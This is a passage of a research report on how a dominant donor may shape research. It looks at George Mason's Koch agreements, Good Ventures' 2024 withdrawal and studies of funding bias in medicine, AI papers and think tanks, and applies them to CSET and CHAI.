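Faculty and students at George Mason University asked for nearly ten years to see its donor agreements, as a professor there recounts in AAUP's *George Mason University’s Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*. Administrators refused to release them and for years denied that Koch money limited academic freedom. In April 2018 a judge examined the refusal, and within days the university gave agreements to a former student, Samantha Parsons. Ángel Cabrera, who had become the university's president after the agreements were signed, then told faculty that they "fall short of the standards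 of academic independence" he expected of any gift, according to CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*.

The Charles Koch Foundation replied in *An open letter to our current and future university partners* (2018) that the agreements dated from 2006 to 2009 and were no longer active. A week later, its representative John Hardin denied that donors had a say in "the hiring or firing" of professors. He added in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants* (2018) that the grants had helped the university hire award-winning teachers. His denial is hard to reconcile with two seats on a selection committee, unless he meant that the university made the final decision.

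People agree on what the agreements said but dispute their effect. A university committee later reviewed hundreds of gift agreements and found nothing "egregious". *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018), by UnKoch My Campus, a campaign group opposed to Koch funding, took the same review as confirmation of the group's concerns. Minutes and votes from the committee that included the donor's two members would be more useful than either reading, because they could show whether those members had ever changed who got a job.

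The university kept its ties to the donor. In March 2018, weeks before the disclosures, George Mason University (2018) announced another $5 million from the Charles Koch Foundation to hire three economists. This time outsiders can read the terms, because the foundation has published the signed seven-year contract, *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (Charles Koch Foundation, 2018).

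Coefficient Giving has not published its signed agreements for CSET or CHAI. Murdick said the funder did not review CSET's hires, though it had stated publicly from the start that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. That condition is much milder than a seat on a selection committee. But outsiders cannot check Murdick's assurance, just as they could not check the assurances George Mason's administrators gave before 2018.

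### Good Ventures' withdrawal, 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving. Five percent of what it gave on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023 would be about $29 million. Good Ventures said it had expanded too fast and its leaders lacked the time to engage with so many causes. It apologized to the grantees and told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also said that the foundation, "not the staff of Open Philanthropy", had made the decision.

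Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced the news in an EA Forum post, *An update from Good Ventures*. He called this heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Neither organization published a list of the areas. Forum users identified research on wild animals, on insects and other invertebrates, and on "digital minds" (whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration).

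Dustin Moskovitz joined the discussion and at one point asked people to quote him rather than paraphrase him. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, had guessed that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna wanted to avoid work that might damage their reputation or that was "weird" in ways that would harm them. Moskovitz first called this "basically right", though he thought the harm extended to the wider movement too. He later withdrew the comment because he felt readers had misunderstood it.

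He then called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow" way to see the decision. Money was less scarce for him than "energy, attention, stress, political influence". In 2019, for example, he funded a group that later supported San Francisco's district attorney, Chesa Boudin. Many locals blamed him for Boudin, although he had not voted for Boudin. He also objected to learning that someone he loathed had been given a platform and that, in his words, "I paid for the platform".

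Reputation was therefore only one of his reasons. The reasons are also hard to separate, because a controversial grant takes up a donor's time and energy partly by attracting criticism. One participant pointed out that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned work that Good Ventures still funded, which suggests that avoiding bad press was not the main aim of the cuts.

Moskovitz's comments weaken the defense that Open Philanthropy's staff, rather than its donors, chose the grants. He wrote that he did not "sufficiently trust" the organization's judgment, and he and his wife overrode it on entire subject areas. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to his staff in the decision, and that the staff would face more constraints on what they could fund.

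Habryka gave the fullest account from a grantee. He said Open Philanthropy kept him waiting six months before telling him it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong. After the 2024 decision, he concluded from an email that Good Ventures was "blacklisting" certain methods, associations and conclusions, as well as narrowing its priorities. Moskovitz did not accept all of this, but agreed that he had needed "broad strokes" because he could not know every grantee. In a 2025 podcast, Habryka said Moskovitz grew more concerned with reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024 (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*). Open Philanthropy disputed his account in writing.

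Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he saw as a way to bring in other donors. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if this had happened, since he too wanted more funders. Another participant thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, to pay for its operations, because a program funded by Open Philanthropy would be less independent of Open Philanthropy. The fund later became CHAI's largest known donor after Open Philanthropy.

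Other grantees fared better. Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals, but another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund its insect research through 2026.

The withdrawal affected some AI research but does not appear to have affected either center. Neither CSET nor CHAI comes up in the forum discussion. Moskovitz wrote that AI safety, CHAI's main subject, deserved more of his resources. Open Philanthropy also gave money to Anca Dragan's laboratory in 2025, after the withdrawal. Without a full list of the abandoned areas, outsiders can't rule out that they included some smaller project at one of the centers.

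In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds again and would consider "a wider range" of proposals in right-of-center AI policy, which suggests it had probably been turning down some right-of-center proposals. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* had argued that a funder this important to a field should disclose any niche it refuses to support. That information could have been especially useful to CSET, a nonpartisan center, in choosing which lawmakers to work with or which policy ideas to study.

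### What grantees say about criticizing their funder

Habryka told Moskovitz that the 2024 decision would make people in the field more cautious about what they said and studied. Moskovitz replied that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. Donors rarely concede this. But he was accepting Habryka's description of how other people felt, and said he did not work in the office, so his reply does not independently confirm Habryka's account.

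An earlier complaint came from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who published a critique of the study of existential risk in December 2021. Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded. She and Kemp wrote that colleagues had warned them they could lose funding if they criticized leading figures in effective altruism. They said they did not know whether this fear was justified.

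Other testimony suggests less constraint. Habryka has harshly criticized Open Philanthropy under his own name, calling its overall portfolio "quite bad for the world" in the 2024 discussion. Jacob Eliosoff, another participant, wrote that he had spent considerable energy criticizing the organization and had heard both frustration and praise from others. At CSET, Murdick described a "firewall" between the funder's priorities and the center's work. No current or former researcher at CSET or CHAI appears to have said publicly that they held back a finding to please Open Philanthropy.

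All of this testimony can mislead, partly because of who is willing to speak. Habryka had lost most of his funding from Open Philanthropy, which gave him a grievance but also left him with less to lose by being frank. Murdick directed a center that depended on the funder and could hardly have said that the funder interfered. Cremer and Kemp were passing on other people's fears, which can spread through a field even if the donor has never punished anyone, and would still make researchers more cautious.

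A lack of public criticism is just as hard to interpret. *Criticism thread* noted how few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy appeared on the EA Forum and invited people to add theirs. Grantees may have been afraid to criticize the funder, satisfied with it, or too poorly informed about its decisions to say anything specific. Anonymity gives critics limited protection, because a detailed complaint often reveals which grant it concerns and, at a center as small as CHAI, might also reveal who wrote it.

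### Which conditions CSET and CHAI meet

A donor seems most likely to constrain an institution when it provides a large share of the money, could not be replaced quickly, and has a stake in the work. Some of the three cases fit this description better than others.

| Institution | Donor's share | Quick replacement? | What the donor had at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| New America | Roughly 3 percent on average | Hard, with a deficit forecast | Google's exposure to antitrust enforcement |
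| George Mason | Small for the university, large for the funded posts | Not easily, with a small endowment | Support for free-market economics |
| Good Ventures' former grantees | Often large | For some, such as Rethink Priorities' insect work | Reputation, time and a sense of responsibility |
| CSET | More than four-fifths up to 2023; unknown since | No, at about $14 million a year | Views on AI policy, shares in Anthropic, reputation |
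| CHAI | About nine-tenths of identified funding | Partly, since the university pays its professors | Views on AI risk, shares in Anthropic, reputation |

The donor's stake is the only factor that is clear in every case. The New America case shows that a small donor can have influence when an institution is anxious about money, so reducing Coefficient Giving's share of CSET's funding would not be enough to protect CSET from donor pressure.

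CSET meets all three conditions, at least for the years in which outsiders can calculate its funder share. CHAI fully meets two and meets the third only for its postdocs and administrative staff, who lack tenure.

What might provoke a donor depends partly on what the donor stands to lose. Google stood to lose money from the policies that Lynn recommended. Moskovitz withdrew from fields that had not criticized him, and he listed fear of political retribution among the burdens of his giving. CSET may therefore be most likely to strain its relationship with him through a political controversy that involves his name, even if he agrees with the report that started it. CSET has already attracted hostile coverage of that kind. Whether Coefficient Giving renews its support will be some evidence of how much such coverage matters, though the funder could have many other reasons for either decision.

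Critics have examined Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington since 2023, and would have had good reason to publicize it if the funder had blocked a CSET report or removed a researcher. They have instead written about salaries, government appointments and policy views. This is fairly good evidence that the funder has not interfered at CSET crudely or often. It is weaker evidence about CHAI, which they have examined much less.

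The documented incidents provide hardly any evidence about quieter kinds of influence. Lynn's dismissal became public because he turned down a deal that would have kept both sides from disparaging each other. New America's severance packages include non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, according to Cohen, and few people can afford to refuse one. It is not publicly known whether departing staff at CSET or CHAI sign anything similar. The Koch agreements stayed private for about a decade, longer than CSET has existed.

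The signed grant agreements would at least show whether the funder has any formal power over hiring or publication. A records request to Berkeley might produce CHAI's agreements, but CSET's will probably stay unpublished unless Georgetown or Coefficient Giving releases them.

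## Statistical studies: does funding change research conclusions?

Incidents like the one at New America become public only when somebody talks. Statistical studies can detect influence that nobody reports, because they compare hundreds of pieces of research by who paid for them. In medicine, such studies have repeatedly found that company-funded research favors the company's products. Researchers know much less about how funding affects conclusions in AI, and hardly anyone has measured the effect of funding from foundations, which have no product to sell.

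### Drug and device studies

The best-known comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach an overall conclusion in its favor.

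If 60 of every 100 independently funded studies reached a favorable conclusion, the second ratio would imply that about 80 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did (60 × 1.34). With the review's margin of error, the range is 71 to 91. The 60 is hypothetical, and the size of the difference depends on it. If only 30 of every 100 independently funded studies were favorable, the same ratio would add about 10 favorable studies per 100 instead of 20.

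In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias. But the review rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Companies might also get better results honestly, by paying to test drugs they have good reason to think will work.

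Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with that problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the alternatives in its trial was 49 percent larger when its maker was involved.

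Most of that gap arose because companies' trials were much more likely to be published if the company's drug had done well. When Oostrom estimated what the unpublished trials would have shown, the gap shrank by between half and nine-tenths, depending on how many such trials she assumed there were. Measurable differences in trial design, such as dose and length, explained only about 4 percent of the gap, though that estimate is very uncertain. The gap also narrowed after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so registration may not be the only cause.

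Comparisons of similar trials across medicine have found smaller effects. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled data on 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant effect of commercial funding overall. Funding made no clear difference in studies that recorded only who had paid. In studies that asked whether the funder could have influenced the trial, trials with a high risk of such influence exaggerated the estimated benefit of treatment by an average of 12 percent. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes a larger project with data on 4,936 trials. Its preliminary estimate, from about a fifth of them, is a 10 percent exaggeration.

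The most useful medical finding for judging CSET is the distinction between funders that only paid for research and funders that also took part in it. If Dewey Murdick was right that Open Philanthropy had no editorial control, CSET's arrangement resembles the trials in which the funder only paid. But these studies did not measure how badly the researchers needed their next grant, which is the main concern at a center with one dominant donor.

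*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor's treatment in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80 percent of those where partners shared the cost. This difference is consistent with a second funder restraining the first, but companies may also look for partners mainly when a treatment is less certain to work, which would produce the same difference.

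Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, disputes that industry money causes a bias of its own, arguing that nobody has identified a clear mechanism or shown convincingly that the money introduces a systematic error. Oostrom's results partly undercut this argument because they point to selective publication as a mechanism, although selective publication also distorts research without industry money. The pattern is also less clear in nutrition research. The review *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* found that industry-sponsored studies more often reached conclusions that favored industry, but the difference was not statistically significant.

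### How a funder's preference can get into research

In Scientific American's *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows*, Bero says industry can skew research by influencing which questions researchers ask, how they design their studies, how they interpret the data and whether they publish. Each of these may have a counterpart at a policy center or an AI safety laboratory.

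| Stage | In a drug trial | In policy or AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Testing a drug only on patients it is likely to help | Studying catastrophic AI risks but never AI's effect on wages |
| Design | Comparing the drug with a weak competitor | Comparing a proposed rule with no rule, or a new safety method with an outdated one |
| Interpretation | Calling a marginal benefit promising | Basing a firm recommendation on thin evidence |
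| Publication | Shelving a trial that failed | Dropping a report that undermines a favored policy |

Selective publication would be harder to detect at a think tank than in medicine, because think tanks have no equivalent of clinical trial registries. Suppose a center finishes ten studies of a policy its donor likes, and five support the policy and five oppose it. If the center publishes all five supportive studies but only three of the others, 63 percent of the published studies support the policy instead of 50 percent, even though each one is accurate. This could happen even if the donor had no right to review drafts, if staff withheld the studies themselves to avoid trouble.

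Interpretation probably matters more in policy research than in medicine. Cochrane found that even in drug and device studies, results and conclusions agreed less often when industry sponsored the study. Policy analysts have more freedom to interpret than researchers reporting a trial, because a policy recommendation depends on how much weight to give to safety, cost or competition with China, which can't be determined from the data.

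The conclusions of CHAI's technical papers depend less on interpretation. If a researcher claims that an attack defeats a Go program, others can test the attack. Study design is a bigger worry than interpretation in these papers, because an AI safety method can look impressive when compared with a poorly chosen alternative.

### AI papers and their funders

The closest studies in AI and related fields are mostly about technology companies. They measure ties, topics and citations, but none tests whether a funder changed a paper's conclusions.

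Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent of the papers disclosed any.

Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred to see users blamed instead of products. However, the researchers could not tell whether the companies had changed anyone's priorities or had supported people whose priorities already suited them. The second explanation, a selection effect, is just as hard to rule out at CSET and CHAI.

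They also checked their method against the CVs of academics who had edited the papers. Public funding statements and lists of company awards revealed only 14 percent of the years in which those editors had received company money. Outsiders who rely on such records could miss most of a researcher's funding. Open Philanthropy's grants to the two centers are much easier to find because the funder published them. But gifts from companies to individual CHAI professors could easily go unnoticed.

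In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) sorted 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences by the funders named in the acknowledgments. Between 2018 and 2022, industry funded 10 percent of papers, and public agencies or nonprofits funded 51 percent. About 12 percent of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with public or nonprofit funding. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. The categories are too broad for this report's subject because they group a government science agency with a foundation that has strong opinions about AI.

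Two other studies looked at research topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six universities, including UC Berkeley. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and aligning them with human intentions before release, while academics came to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. Both groups neglected what happens once people use the products. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems such as medical use, persuasion or misinformation. Because universities neglected these problems almost as much as companies did, corporate incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

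In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. AI safety grew from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook AI ethics. Only 11 percent of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Part of this gap follows from the study's definition of ethics research as work on harms to people and groups. Silva attributes the rise of AI safety partly to "political and monetary influence", but did not sort the papers by funder, so the study cannot test that claim.

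Sorting them would be difficult anyway. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of funding and the use of AI models in science, found no funding section or acknowledgment in 44 percent of the papers collected. Many researchers therefore count employers instead of funders. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found at least one industry-affiliated author on 28 percent of papers about language processing, and on more than a third in 2024. That method would show Anca Dragan's job at Google DeepMind but not grants from Open Philanthropy.

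Concern about company money in AI research is older than these studies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) counted computer science professors who had ever worked for large technology companies or taken their money, and compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco industry. It found a clear conflict of interest "regardless of intentions", but counting ties cannot show how they affected anyone's findings.

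### Foundations and think tanks

No published study appears to have compared the conclusions of research funded by one philanthropic foundation with those of similar research that had other funders. Medical researchers usually include nonprofit funding in the neutral comparison group. For example, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40 percent of industry-supported reviews recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. More importantly, this design cannot detect bias from foundation funding because it groups foundation-funded research with unfunded research.

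The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) lists philanthropic organizations alongside governments and companies as sponsors of health research, and notes that different sponsors might influence results in their own favor.

The most relevant evidence on philanthropic money comes from research on journalism. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed 74 representatives of the foundations most active in funding nonprofit international news, as well as journalists they supported. Foundations usually paid for coverage of particular themes, and journalists then concentrated on a fairly narrow range of subjects that matched the funders' priorities. City, University of London's *Foundation funding changes international reporting* describes the effect as unintentional.

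Global health and human trafficking attracted more support than human rights and press freedom, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Philanthropy Affects the Shape of Nonprofit Journalism*. Stories about press freedom became rarer without anyone having to forbid them. Most of CSET's founding money was general support, which should weaken this effect because it was not tied to a theme. But the donor had already chosen a theme when it decided to found a center on security and emerging technology.

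Scott also told Columbia Journalism Review that very few of the outlets would survive without foundations. A fair assessment of such funding has to include the reporting that would not exist without it, and likewise CSET's translations and CHAI's doctoral students.

Studies of think tanks have found similar patterns but have not established causes. Sinclair's *Why British foreign policy think tanks defend the status quo* reports that researchers investigated the funding of 45 leading think tanks, interviewed staff, and concluded that conflicts of interest had made self-censorship endemic. The interviews cannot show how common self-censorship is at other think tanks.

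In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, Freeman (2023) found a clear correlation between arms industry funding and think tanks' recommendations on the war in Ukraine. He did not try to show that the money caused the recommendations, and defense companies may choose to fund think tanks that already favor military aid. Freeman's publisher, the Quincy Institute, argues for a more restrained foreign policy, so it also had a stake in the answer.

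Many leading American think tanks disclose nothing about their funding, which limits this kind of research. A study that leaves them out may miss the think tanks with the most reason to hide their funding.

### A funder with beliefs instead of a drug

The best reason to expect less bias from Coefficient Giving than from a drug company is that a foundation that wants to reduce the risks of AI gains nothing by overestimating them, while a drug company profits when doctors overestimate its product. If the foundation is wrong about the risks, it wastes its money. Coefficient Giving's grants also covered whole research programs, so most individual CSET reports had no conclusion that the funder would obviously prefer.

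But people can defend a belief as stubbornly as a product. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) describes William McBride, an obstetrician who had discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects. He was so convinced that another drug, Debendox, did the same that he falsified data to prove it. Foundation staff who have spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a theory of AI risk also have reputations invested in it, so they may underrate a skeptical proposal even if they are honest.

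Few studies have measured how much such beliefs matter. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues found that the evidence consists mainly of a few observational studies, which vary in quality and have rarely been repeated. Disclosure is also uneven. In a sample of 200 clinical trials, 57 percent disclosed financial interests and 4 percent disclosed non-financial ones.

Beliefs are also harder to manage than money, because a researcher can sell shares or step out of a project but cannot, during a study, stop believing that AI is dangerous. One remedy the review discusses is to add people who do not share the conflict, such as a peer reviewer from a different school of thought. A center could ask a well-informed skeptic of catastrophic AI risk to review its reports on the subject.

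Moskovitz reportedly moved Anthropic shares to his charity, which makes the comparison with medicine more apt again. The shares matter little for most of CSET's subjects, such as Chinese science policy. But if CSET studied a rule that would restrict Anthropic or burden its competitors, the charity's position would be much more like a drug company's.

### Does disclosure help readers?

Telling readers about a conflict of interest makes them trust research less. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues ran a randomized survey of economists and a representative sample of Americans (*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, 2025), and found that a conflict reduced trust in a paper's findings by an average of 28 percent. The conflicts included financial, professional and ideological stakes, and the reduction varied a good deal between types.

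The same researchers estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 61 percent as much to readers as one without a conflict. This 39 percent gap is larger than the 28 percent one because readers who know nothing about a paper's authors already allow for some chance of a conflict. The estimate therefore depends on how common conflicts are. ProMarket, an economics publication, accepted the logic but questioned the assumptions.

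A discount of this kind does not correct the bias in any particular paper. A reader who trusts every CSET report 28 percent less because of the center's main donor will undervalue the unbiased reports and may still overvalue a badly biased one. The reader can't tell from the disclosure which reports are biased, or in which direction.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make its effects worse, as in a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues that *Keeping a Clean Reputation* discusses. One possible reason is that advisers who have admitted a conflict feel freer to exaggerate, while the people they advise do not discount the advice enough. The risk is probably lower for published research than for private advice, because other experts can check the research.

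Readers' trust fell by about half when they learned that a company supplying data had the right to review a paper's results, and rose by 12 percent when they learned that the company had given up that right, according to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*. Donors and data suppliers are different, but the result suggests that CSET and CHAI would gain credibility by publishing grant terms that rule out any review by the funder, since a donor list alone gives readers a reason for suspicion and no reassurance.

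### What effect is plausible for a center with one dominant donor?

Funding is most likely to affect the choice of subjects. Studies of social media research and foundation-funded journalism both found that topics matched funders' interests, and neither finding depended on evidence of interference. At CSET and CHAI, this would mean more work on the dangers of advanced AI and less on subjects that another donor might have found equally important.

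Funding may affect the centers' conclusions, but the effect is probably small. When Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled trials from across medicine, payment alone made no clear difference, but trials at high risk of funder influence exaggerated treatment effects by an average of 12 percent. Oostrom found a 49 percent gap for psychiatric drugs, but most of it came from selective publication. If the centers' donor stays out of their research, a modest bias in wording, or in which studies get finished, is more plausible than a wholesale reversal of findings. The evidence is also consistent with no effect, and a modest bias would be hard to detect at centers this small.

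The medical percentages cannot be used to estimate the effect of funding at either center. A drug's benefit can be exaggerated by 12 percent, but a report on export controls may contain a dozen judgments and no single measure of success. The medical figures are also averages over many sponsors, whereas CSET and CHAI share one sponsor, which might be much more restrained than a typical drug company or care much more about a few subjects.

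Medicine also has rival sponsors, which helps readers detect bias. Oostrom found the largest gap, 83 percent, when comparing only industry-funded trials, where one company's favored drug could be another's competitor. Wyeth and the maker of Prozac, for example, want opposite results. AI safety has few other donors as large as Coefficient Giving, so it is harder to detect a bias by comparing research with different funders. Many of the other organizations with enough money to fund such research are AI companies.
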